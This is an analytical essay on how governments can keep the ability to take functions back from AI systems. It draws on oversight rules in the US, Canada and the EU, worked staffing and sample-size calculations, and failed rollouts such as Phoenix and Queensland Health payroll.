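# Designing Reversible Delegation of Government Functions to AI

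## What it takes for a government to take a function back

Governments have used computers to calculate taxes and benefits for decades. AI systems now also read applications, draft letters, pick companies for inspection and, in some places, decide cases. AI agents, a newer kind, can look up a record, compare it with the rules, issue a decision and notify the claimant with little or no human involvement. A department that gives a function to such a system usually hopes to save time or money, and after a while it may no longer employ the people who used to do the work. If the system then fails, the supplier goes under, or voters elect a government that dislikes the results, someone has to work out how the department can take the function back.

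Delegation to AI means giving an AI system work that officials used to do and acting on its output without redoing that work. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to tidy a letter has delegated little, but an office that pays or refuses claims based on a system's output has delegated the function, even if an official clicks "approve" each time. Delegation is reversible if people can resume the function within a set time and at a bearable cost.

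Lawyers have long thought about delegation, but mostly about how to enter into it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law, the rules under which legislatures give power to expert agencies. It concludes that a delegation should serve specific and limited purposes, that some matters may be unfit to delegate at all, and that whoever receives the power should give true reasons for each decision. These principles were written for the governance of AI itself and apply well enough to a benefits office, but they don't cover how a government takes a function back.

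### Overriding, switching and handing back

Talk of "keeping control" of an AI system tends to run together three acts that need quite different preparation.

A handback returns a function from an AI system to human staff. It differs from an override, in which an official changes the outcome of one case, for example by granting a claim the system refused, while the system goes on deciding the others. It also differs from a supplier switch, which replaces one company's AI system with another's.

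An office may be able to override an AI system's decisions or change its supplier without being able to return the function to human staff. Its supervisors may override decisions every day even though no one there could run the whole function for a week. It may have an excellent contract for changing suppliers but no caseworkers. Returning the function to staff is the hardest of the three, and it is the one needed if the problem affects every available AI system, or if a court or parliament decides that people should do the work.

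Taking a function back requires four things. Somebody must have the legal power to stop the system. The office needs working copies of its data and of the software around the AI, such as the case database and the payment system, because caseworkers can't pay anyone if these are locked on a supplier's server. It needs case records that a person can use, so that a caseworker who opens a half-finished claim can see what the system has checked and why it favoured a particular decision. It also needs fallback capacity, meaning people who can do the work and the premises, tools and procedures to do it with.

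To take a function back, a government needs more than staff and the power to stop the system, as Denmark found with conventional software rather than AI. Its tax administration, SKAT, ran an automated debt-collection system called EFI from 2013. The authorities suspended automated collection in September 2015 because of faults in EFI, according to *In case of debt collection errors*, a Danish Debt Collection Agency notice to debtors whose payments the agency was rechecking. SKAT also had about 1,200 collection staff while EFI was still running, according to a note published by Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, which reported elsewhere that SKAT had already moved staff in from other functions to do manual work.

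Denmark lacked working software and reliable records. Errors in the data could make a lapsed debt look new, and a caseworker who collected it would have broken the law. In 2019, four years after the stop, caseworkers checked about 400,000 debt items by hand and cleared about 325,000 for lawful collection, according to *Oprydning* (2019), a notice from the same agency under its Danish name, Gældsstyrelsen. The Copenhagen Post's *Danes owe the state over 90 billion kroner on unpaid tax* (2016) reported that the debts grew by 19.3 billion kroner from June 2015 to June 2016 and attributed the rise to the collapse of EFI. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since the total was growing before the stop.

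### The recovery-time test

How fast a handback has to be depends on the function. The tolerable outage is the longest time that a function can stop or slow before serious harm follows. Recovery time runs from the decision to stop the AI system until people handle the required share of the work. A delegation is reversible in practice only if

recovery time < tolerable outage.

A statistical bulletin can wait for months. A payment that keeps a family housed might have a tolerable outage of a few weeks.

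The test measures time from the decision to stop, so it excludes any period when a fault goes unnoticed or unadmitted. Most of the harm can occur during that period. A Project Syndicate commentary by Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026), describes how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms for assessing how much home care people needed. Some severely disabled people lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care before the courts ordered a halt. A quick handback after that would not have prevented those losses.

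A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000,000 claims a year. Each claim takes a caseworker 45 minutes, so a caseworker who works 1,500 hours a year decides 2,000 claims, and the office employs 500 caseworkers. It then gives the function to an AI system and keeps 50 of the caseworkers.

Now the office has to stop the system for 90 days. About 247,000 claims arrive in that time (1,000,000 × 90/365). The 50 caseworkers decide about 25,000, and 222,000 wait. Because the queue grows by nearly 2,500 claims a day, its length is simply proportional to the length of the stop:

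| Days without the AI system | Claims that arrive | Claims that 50 caseworkers decide | Claims left waiting | Extra caseworkers, beyond 500, to clear the queue in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82,000 | 8,000 | 74,000 | 37 |
| 90 | 247,000 | 25,000 | 222,000 | 111 |
| 180 | 493,000 | 49,000 | 444,000 | 222 |

Even if all 500 caseworkers came back on day 91, the queue would not shrink, because 500 is only enough to keep pace with new claims. If the office can instead repair the AI system and switch it back on, the queue might be gone within days, so a pause for repairs is much less disruptive than a handback.

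These figures are, if anything, optimistic. They hold only if the 50 remaining caseworkers drop all other work (appeals, unusual cases, checks on the system) and still work at the old pace, and if claims arrive evenly through the year. A recession at the time of the stop would make the figures worse.

To apply the test, the office must decide what share of the work people need to handle. If the share is 60 per cent, the office needs 300 caseworkers, 250 more than it has. If hiring and training them takes six months and claimants can tolerate an outage of only one, the office fails the test by five months. It could pass by keeping trained people available, which would shorten the recovery time. It could also lengthen the tolerable outage, for example by making provisional payments to everyone in the queue, though some of that money would go to people who don't qualify.

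Alternatively, the office could aim to decide a smaller share of claims. Fifty caseworkers can decide a tenth of all claims from the first day. If no more than a tenth of claims cannot wait, the office passes the test almost at once, provided someone can identify those claims, which again depends on the records.

### Half a government in two years

A determined minister could fix a single office that has only 50 caseworkers left, but the United Arab Emirates plans to delegate far more. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The government's own account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Over that period the government will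 judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new model. The rollout will proceed in phases, with continuous assessment to prepare for each extension. The account contains no procedure for withdrawing a system, and ministers rated partly on speed have little reason to create one.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They point to the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, in which authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud, and observe that each such scandal involved one system in one agency. They argue that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while an agent's can reach thousands before anyone notices. When each automated step builds on the one before, investigators may also be unable to reconstruct what went wrong.

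The plan has since become more detailed, and its wording has softened. The first four agents cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The Week (2026) reported in August that officials will keep judgement over consequential matters. In September the Cabinet unveiled an adviser made up of 32 AI assistants, which analyse policies and legislation and send recommendations to ministers (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*, 2026). The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November refers to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to the state news agency (WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026).

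The difference between "autonomous" and "supported by" matters a great deal for reversibility. If a caseworker still decides each claim with help from an AI assistant, staff are still doing the work and a handback is almost trivial. If agents decide and a few supervisors watch, the benefits-office calculation applies, possibly to dozens of services at once. A government could meet a 50 per cent target with either arrangement.

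Of the four requirements, the November strategy helps most with working copies. It sets a target of running at least 90 per cent of the agentic models and systems inside secure government infrastructure, on a shared platform called FedAI. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government announced 17 partners for the platform two days later. A state that hosts its own systems is less exposed to a supplier withdrawing, but it may be more exposed to a failure of the shared platform, which could stop many functions on the same day. The government is also training 80,000 federal employees in what the May announcement (WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026)) describes as agentic AI tools and technologies. Learning to supervise an agent that renews residence permits does not teach an employee how to renew them without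 it.

### Would it matter if people could not take the work back?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument that losing human staff is more serious than losing an obsolete trade, even if the AI systems do the work better.

They suggest that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because states need people to pay taxes, fight, comply voluntarily, and staff every office. Officials use discretion in applying laws, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state has to find people for its security services. As evidence of this dependence, they cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens because they need them less. AI could make states less dependent on people in each of these ways by producing much of the taxable wealth, staffing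 the security services, and drafting and interpreting the law.

Governments might let this happen to compete with other states, cut costs, or gain staff who never take bribes or challenge authority on principle. Services might improve and corruption might fall even as votes and consultations gradually lost their effect. Kulveit and colleagues describe an effect in the economy that also matters for fallback capacity. Once people expect a task to be automated, employers stop training for it and workers stop learning it, so the skills decline before automation is complete.

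The argument is theoretical, and some parts are weaker than others. The comparison with rentier states is about where a state gets its money, which is a different matter from who processes its claims. States with enormous human bureaucracies have also done terrible things, as the paper acknowledges, so dependence on staff is at best a partial protection. But a government that cannot do a piece of work without an AI system has fewer choices about that system, and this much more modest version of the argument is enough to justify planning for a handback.

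Reversible delegation also addresses the worry only partly. The protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from governments needing human officials every day. A reserve of caseworkers who are never called in only keeps open the possibility of restoring that need.

Refusing to automate is also risky. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) worry that automation could make the state too powerful, but also that a government far less capable than private actors with advanced AI could lose its legitimacy. They favour hybrid institutions that keep meaningful human oversight.

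The opposing view is that automation makes government easier to change. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that replacing tens of thousands of officials is a huge undertaking, while swapping one AI for another, or altering its rules, would be much simpler. Caputo adds that once a fault in an algorithm is found, it can often be corrected in a way that may be impossible with people. On this view, a newly elected government is better off inheriting an automated benefits office than 500 caseworkers with settled habits.

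Schneier and Sanders mainly warn that without the civil service, which they say acts as ballast, a president could redirect a welfare programme towards one group and against another by changing a single instruction. They allow that being able to change policy this easily could also let new leaders carry out what voters asked for. *AI in Government*, a later essay on Schneier on Security, repeats the hope that a different administration might use the technology well.

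Both halves of their case are about switching suppliers and changing instructions. For those changes, software does seem broadly easier to replace than people. That does not carry over to a handback, because the office has to find people to do the work, which takes longer the more completely software has replaced them. Replacing software can also be slow. The Local (2023) reported that in March 2023, seven and a half years after Denmark suspended automated collection, a large amount of debt was still in an old system that could not collect from wages, and the agency was still moving debts to the new one.

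## Rules that let officials override or switch off an AI system

The legal power to stop a system is probably the easiest to establish of the four things a handback needs, because a government can create it by writing a rule. The United States, Canada and the European Union have each written rules that let officials correct or halt an AI system, but the rules differ in how much planning they require for what happens next.

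### What the United States requires

American federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's management policies. Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster, and a companion, M-25-22, covers contracts. The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply only to what OMB calls high-impact AI.

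A use of AI is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding requests for critical benefits, checking whether people remain eligible and detecting fraud, so the presumption would cover the benefits office's system. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition.

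Putting a person in the loop does not by itself take a system out of the category. But an agency could argue that the AI's output is only one of several inputs, and so not a principal basis for the decision. An office could make that argument even if its caseworkers only glance at each recommendation before approving it and never disagree with one.

OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so its memorandum would probably not cover an American equivalent of EFI, the Danish debt-collection system. The memorandum also does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its practices for high-impact AI.

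For everything else that counts as high-impact, an agency must do seven things:

1. Test the system before deployment. An agency that has no access to the code or the model can send the system queries and study the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
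3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train the people who operate the system to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and intervention, with a fail-safe "when practicable".
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment, and use their comments.

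Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they do all this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the comply-or-stop rule to a memorandum that OMB issued under President Biden in March 2024. They find that the Trump administration's replacement kept much of the structure despite the change in priorities. Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum and so has some stake in its having lasted, but the new text supports the article's finding on this point. So a duty to stop can survive a change of government, but this one rests only on a memorandum, which OMB replaced after about a year and could replace again. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who thinks a system should be switched off depends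 on the agency or OMB to agree.

### Who does the work after the stop

OMB does not define "safely". If the benefits office switched its system off overnight, it would have discontinued it, but nearly 2,500 more claims would go undecided every day, which is hard to call safe for the claimants. If the office instead ran the system for another six months while it hired people, a non-compliant system would decide about half a million claims. The memorandum gives no guidance on choosing between these options, and they are the only ones available to an agency that has not prepared.

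The duty applies to the AI functionality, not to the whole information system around it, so the case database and payment software can keep running. This helps only if the system's builders made the AI a part that the office can disconnect.

The fail-safe requirement is weaker than it sounds because it applies only when a fail-safe is practicable and consistent with existing agency practices. Fail-safes also suit machinery better than casework. A railway signal can turn red when it loses power because a stopped train is usually safe, but a benefits system that stops paying does harm. The nearest equivalent would be a default that keeps paying existing claimants their last confirmed amount and sends urgent new claims straight to staff. Someone would have to design this default in advance, and an agency that has never done anything similar could say that it does not fit existing practice.

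The memorandum does not require agencies to keep staff who could take over the function. Its training requirement covers operating the AI, and its workforce passages cover technical talent and learning to use AI well. A few provisions come close to requiring this. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that performs badly, and a conscientious agency would name the replacement staff in it. The impact assessment must cover the effects of not using AI as well as using it, so it would be a natural place to record how long the office could cope without the system.

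The right to a human review probably does most to preserve skills, because people have to keep deciding claims. If one claimant in twenty asked for a review, and a review took as long as an original decision, the benefits office would handle 50,000 reviews a year, enough full-time work for 25 caseworkers. Those caseworkers would stay in practice, but the office needs 300 people to handle 60 per cent of its claims.

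### Pilots and waivers

OMB exempts a pilot from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. If a benefits office with a million claims a year sent 5 per cent of them through a pilot, it would decide 50,000 claims a year under the exemption.

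A pilot that moves claims from caseworkers to an AI system does little damage to reversibility at first, since the caseworkers are still there and can take the claims back the next morning. That becomes harder if the pilot drags on while caseworkers leave and nobody replaces them. A pilot needs to be certified only once, while a waiver must be certified again every year. However, an agency that kept a pilot going for years would have trouble calling its duration limited.

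A chief AI officer may waive one or more of the required practices for a particular system after finding in writing, based on a risk assessment, that following them would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The second finding becomes easier to make as an agency grows more dependent on a system. Suppose the benefits office discovers that it never tested its system properly, and that doing so would mean suspending it for 60 days. If the office still employs 500 caseworkers, it can hardly claim that the suspension would impede critical operations, because the caseworkers would decide the claims. If only 50 are left, the same suspension would leave about 148,000 claims waiting. The case for a waiver is then much stronger, even though the system is no better, because the office has cut the staff who could do the work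 instead. The first finding also becomes easier to make, since leaving 148,000 people without a decision is itself a risk to their rights.

The wording is narrower than this example suggests, because the impediment has to come from fulfilling the requirement. An agency can train its operators, collect public comments or write an assessment while the system runs. Dependence strengthens the case mainly where compliance needs a pause, or where the agency can't comply and would otherwise have to stop, which is when the duty to stop matters most.

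OMB has added some checks on waivers. The chief AI officer may not delegate the decision to grant one, must certify each year that it is still valid, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. It is uncertain how much these checks limit waivers, because the same officer's job includes promoting AI adoption in the agency.

A waiver may also be the right decision, since claimants could well be better off with an imperfectly tested system than with no decision for months. I worry about next year's certification, because nothing requires the office to have become less dependent on the system by then. One remedy would be to require any agency that relies on the second ground to rebuild enough fallback capacity that the ground no longer applies. The benefits office would need about 250 more trained caseworkers, and the prospect of paying for them might discourage it from letting so many go in the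 first place.

Each agency must publish a summary of every waiver and of every finding that a listed use is not high-impact, or state that it has none. A short list of waivers could mean that the agency complies, or that it relies on pilots and on findings that its systems are not high-impact. OMB does not require a similar notice when an agency stops a system, so the published record will contain more about exemptions than about stops, and nothing about who did the work afterwards.

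Courts or the authorities themselves ordered the stops in Arkansas, Idaho and Denmark, so those cases cannot show whether rules like OMB's work. They do show that a court may order a stop, and it need not wait until the agency has staff ready.

### Canada's contingency duty

Canada's rules are older and, on paper, come closer to requiring a fallback. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, so a department cannot avoid it by arguing that a system was not the principal basis for a decision. The directive's definition also includes the rule-following software that OMB leaves out.

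Each system gets an impact level from I to IV. At Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

The 2023 text also requires departments, at the higher levels, to set up "system recovery strategies, business continuity plans" and other controls in case the system is unavailable. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a fallback, but it deals with crashes, where the usual remedy is to get the system running again. A plan to restore the server does not provide the people a department would need if it switched off a working system because its decisions were wrong.

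The duty has also become less specific over time. The Government of Canada's 2021 text called for "contingency systems and/or processes". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* then recommended aligning the requirement's wording with security policy, and the 2023 text refers to IT and business continuity management. In 2024 officials proposed removing the requirement because, according to the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), it was redundant with the government's security policy.

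If the officials were right that the item was redundant, deleting it would leave departments with the same obligation as before. But it would also remove the item from the list that the senior official in charge of the programme must answer for, and that official decides how many caseworkers to keep.

It is unclear whether the proposed deletion of the continuity duty went through when the government amended the Directive in June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). In the 2023 text, three duties, on training, continuity and security, came between those on gender-based analysis and legal advice. The draft in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) left only two. The section numbers cited in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, again leave room for three. The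 continuity duty may therefore have survived, though a new duty could equally have taken its place.

According to the same page, officials work out the impact level by answering 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If they score at least 80 per cent on mitigation, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. Level III begins at 51 per cent of the maximum risk score. A benefits system with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent and is in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With the mitigation deduction, its score falls to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, which puts it in Level II, where the system may decide alone.

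The deduction is a reasonable reward for consulting people and checking data, but a department could do well in all four mitigation categories (consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy) with no staff left who can decide a claim. The tool's assessment of reversibility covers whether the effects of a decision on a person can be undone, but not whether staff could take the function back.

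Canadian officials evidently had doubts about compliance too. Under their 2024 proposals, a senior official in each department would confirm to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat that a system meets the Directive before it is launched, and the secretariat would publish a yearly summary. Departments would also record human overrides and use them to find faults. These records would help show whether oversight is real. If the benefits office's supervisors changed only three decisions in a million, for example, an auditor would have reason to check how many decisions they had read.

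### The European duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk, so both articles would apply to a benefits office in a member state. Neither article requires the office to keep people who could decide claims while the system is stopped.

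These duties do not apply yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already requires human involvement in automated decisions to be meaningful, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains. A department can use the delay to decide how many caseworkers it would need if it halted the system, since it will face that question under either law.

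### Whether people can do what the rules assume

All of these rules depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that these policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, after which the public would have a say.

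The benefits office shows how easily the first problem arises. Its 50 caseworkers work a total of 75,000 hours a year. If the law required a person to make the final decision on each of the million claims, they would have four and a half minutes per claim, compared with the 45 minutes a caseworker used to take. Even with diligent caseworkers, the review could become a formality. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a law firm's guide to new British legislation, points to established research finding that reviewers frequently rubber-stamp an algorithm's output. It predicts that AI agents will worsen this because a reviewer will struggle to follow an entire automated process independently.

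Defenders of human oversight accept much of this and conclude that governments should carry out oversight properly. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (2025), adopted by an international body of privacy regulators, warns that individuals are at risk when the people supervising a system cannot do so adequately. It also holds that genuine oversight makes institutions more accountable. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that oversight without the right safeguards may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off.

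The two sides disagree partly about cost, where they may be closer than they look. Suppose a caseworker with a good AI assistant needs 15 minutes to check a claim properly. The office then needs about 167 caseworkers instead of 50, and loses a good part of its savings. But those 167 people know the rules and handle real claims every day, so if the AI system stopped, they could decide a third of all claims unaided from the first morning. Oversight that Green would accept as real therefore also provides fallback capacity, while a four-minute check provides very little oversight or fallback capacity.

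Another reply to Green is that people need not catch errors one claim at a time. A supervisor who can't tell that a particular refusal is wrong may still notice that refusals have doubled since last month, and the monitoring OMB requires is meant to detect such changes. This seems right, and it makes the power to switch the system off more useful than the power to override single decisions. Monitoring works less well for errors that were there from the start, because the figures then show no change. Switching the system off is also harder for the supervisor. Overriding a refusal takes a few minutes, but switching the system off with only 50 caseworkers left makes the supervisor responsible for a queue that grows every day. The supervisor therefore has strong reason to wait for more evidence while the system keeps deciding claims.

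## Parallel running, pilots and staged rollout

The benefits office would do best to test its AI system before it lets 450 caseworkers go. Organisations that replace payroll software often test it through parallel running, in which the old and new processes do the same work at the same time and someone compares the results. A staged rollout can follow, in which the new system takes over a small share of the work, then more, and the organisation decides at each step whether to continue, wait or withdraw.

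*Governing with AI*, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, recommends that governments start with small, well-defined projects, monitor the effects on service quality, workloads and fairness, then extend what works and abandon what doesn't. It also advises against waiting until every risk is gone. Few people would object to this advice, but it is hard to keep the option of abandoning a system once half the office depends on it.

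### From silent running to full use

In the benefits office, the sequence could start with silent running. Caseworkers decide claims as usual without seeing the AI system's answers, and the office compares the two sets of decisions afterwards. The AI system then decides 5 per cent of claims for real, then half, then all of them. The thresholds below are illustrations, so the office should write down its own before each stage begins.

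| Stage | Claims the AI system decides in a year | What the office measures | When the office withdraws the system | Caseworkers needed to take the claims back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | None | Errors by staff and by the AI system on the same claims | Its error rate is 3 points above the staff's | 0 |
| Small share | 50,000 | Successful appeals, failed payments, delays | Claimants win clearly more appeals than in the staff-decided group | 25 |
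| Half | 500,000 | Rare, severe errors; performance under load; whether supervisors keep up | Severe errors are twice as common as among staff | 250 |
| All | 1,000,000 | A full year, including its busiest weeks | Any of the above, measured against the staff's earlier results | 500 |

Silent running is safe because no claimant receives the AI system's decision. For the same reason, it can't show whether claimants understand the letters, whether they appeal, or whether the payment software accepts what the AI system sends it. The office learns those things once the system decides real claims. If the office picks the 5 per cent at random, the claims that staff decide in the same weeks form a comparison group.

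The last column shows why the office has to keep the old process whole. If it cut its staff to 250 at the half-way stage, withdrawing the AI system would leave nearly 1,400 claims undecided every day. If it keeps all 500, it can withdraw the system the next morning, but it pays 250 people who have no new claims to decide. They could handle appeals and recheck a sample of the system's decisions, work the office needs done anyway. Someone must also update the old forms, software and instructions whenever the law changes, or the caseworkers will return to a process that no longer fits the rules.

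A result also applies only to the version of the system the office tested. If the supplier replaces the underlying model during the half-way stage, the office should repeat the silent running on the new model before it relies on the earlier figures.

### How many claims a test needs

Suppose caseworkers get 5 per cent of claims wrong, and the office wants to know whether the AI system gets 8 per cent wrong. That difference would mean 30,000 more wrong decisions a year. Before the test, the office has to choose a significance level and a power. The significance level, usually 5 per cent, is the chance of finding a difference when the two error rates are the same. The power, usually 80 per cent, is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

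If staff decide one random sample of claims and the AI system decides another, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055 claims.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 1,060. Because the difference is squared in the formula, detecting a smaller difference requires a much larger sample. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6.5 per cent, for example, takes about 3,800 claims in each sample. Even with 1,060 claims in each sample, one test in five would miss a system that really gets 8 per cent wrong.

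In silent running, both processes decide the same claims, so the test usually needs fewer claims. Staff and software tend to get the same difficult claims wrong, and these shared errors don't help show which is worse. If the AI system also gets half of the claims that staff get wrong, wrong, about 700 claims are enough. If their errors were unrelated, the office would need about 1,060, still half the 2,120 that two separate samples require.

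The caseworker may be wrong, so someone else has to establish the right answer. When the only choice is to grant or refuse, a senior official needs to settle only the claims on which staff and the AI system disagree, about 56 of the 700. At 45 minutes each, that takes 42 hours. The staff would have decided the 700 claims anyway, so silent running adds very little labour. But checking only disagreements misses the mistakes that both make, and an AI system trained on the office's past decisions may well have learned to repeat the office's mistakes. The senior official should therefore also check some of the claims on which the two agree.

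Severe errors, such as wrongly stopping a family's entire income, should be much rarer and therefore much harder to measure. If staff make such an error in 1 claim in 10,000 and the AI system in 2, the same formula requires about 235,000 claims in each sample. A small test that finds no severe errors provides little reassurance. As a rule of thumb, after n claims without a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 1,060 claims, that is nearly 3 in 1,000, or about 2,800 families a year.

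The AI system would take nearly five years to decide 235,000 claims if it handled 5 per cent of them, and just under six months if it handled half. The office can look for some severe errors sooner by testing the system on invented cases designed to provoke them, but it can measure how often those errors happen in practice only once the system is deciding a large share of claims. This is the best argument for keeping the caseworkers until then.

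### Two payrolls that went live anyway

Canada and the Australian state of Queensland both skipped important parts of this sequence. Their systems were payroll software rather than AI, and payroll is easier to test than casework because the rules usually determine the right answer.

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It expected the replacement, Phoenix, and a new central pay office to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year, largely by employing fewer pay advisers, who process pay and correct errors. It eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions and created 550 posts, 460 of them for advisers, at the new office in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

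Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge of the Phoenix pay system, planned to pilot it in one department while the old system went on processing pay. In June 2015 the project's executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The defects were a good reason to delay the launch and run the pilot later.

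Gartner, a consultancy hired by another part of the government, recommended in February 2016 that Phoenix start in a few departments with simpler pay and that the old system run in parallel. The project's executives did not consider these recommendations before the launch. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies thirteen days after Gartner delivered its report, and in the other 67 eight weeks later.

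By then the government had too few experienced people to go back. Before the reorganisation, each pay adviser handled an average of 184 employees. In July 2015 the advisers in Miramichi, many of them new to the job, could handle about 150 each, yet the department still expected them to handle 400 once Phoenix arrived. In January 2016, officials told the heads of other departments that one risk of postponing the launch was a lack of money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. The government had counted on the savings before it had a system that could deliver them, and the cuts then became a reason to launch.

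The contingency plan also included no way to return to the old pay system. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep operating while staff dealt with the problems. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that by June 2017, errors had left more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments outstanding. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* lists "reducing capacity too early" among the problems that a 2018 independent review identified.

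Queensland Health, the state's health department, tested its new payroll system in parallel with the old one, LATTICE, which the supplier no longer supported. The department had about 78,000 employees and more than 24,000 combinations of pay rules, but testers compared less and less as the launch approached. In July 2009 they compared individual pay in the two systems for a tenth of employees, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010). After that, they compared only average fortnightly totals.

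Totals can match even if many individual payments are wrong, because overpayments and underpayments cancel out. The last comparison, in February 2010, also left out casual staff and overtime, and it showed a difference of only 30,000 Australian dollars. After the launch on 14 March, casual staff were among those who reported significant pay problems. The July test had also been too small, since 7,800 employees can't cover 24,000 combinations of rules. SAP, the company behind the new payroll software, had recommended a full parallel pay run, but the project board refused because of its size and complexity. The board also never repeated the individual comparison in the eight months before the launch, although the system changed a good deal in that time.

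The board also relaxed its own conditions. In July 2009 it revised the definitions of severity, which downgraded some major defects to minor, and it agreed that the system could pass testing with major defects still open if there was a plan to manage them. The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry concluded that if the parties had kept to their original controls, the system would never have reached the point where they had to make serious compromises to launch. A benefits office should expect to be tempted in the same way, so someone outside the project should be in charge of the conditions for withdrawal, and only that person should be able to change them.

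The people involved in Queensland feared that LATTICE might collapse and leave all the staff unpaid, and the chair of the board said there was "very little option" but to launch. The commissioner rejected this justification. He found that even if the risk was high, the board should have postponed the launch and arranged to keep LATTICE going, which a government unit had prepared to do. Still, parallel running works only if the old process can last until the tests are over. A benefits office that automates because its caseworkers are retiring faster than it can replace them may have to spend money on recruiting before it can run a proper test.

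### Slower rollouts

Britain took much longer over Universal Credit, which replaces six benefits with one. After serious problems with management and software, the Department for Work and Pensions reset the programme in 2013 and gave up its plan for a quick national launch. The department started in a few job centres in north-west England with the simplest claims, from single unemployed people without children. Over the following years it added couples, families and the rest of the country, while the old benefits continued for everyone else.

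The slow pace limited how many people early faults could hurt, but it didn't keep withdrawal possible indefinitely. In 2018 the National Audit Office doubted that the programme would ever be value for money, but concluded that there was no practical alternative to continuing. Each extension had moved more claimants and staff onto the new benefit, which made stopping harder. A staged rollout can be withdrawn only while someone still maintains the old process.

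Canada is replacing Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce, and the plan is much closer to what Gartner proposed in 2016. Departments will move in waves, starting with three organisations in 2027, and both systems will run until everyone has moved, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The first wave covers about 30,000 of 431,000 employees, according to *Government moves forward with Dayforce* by the public-service union PIPSC.

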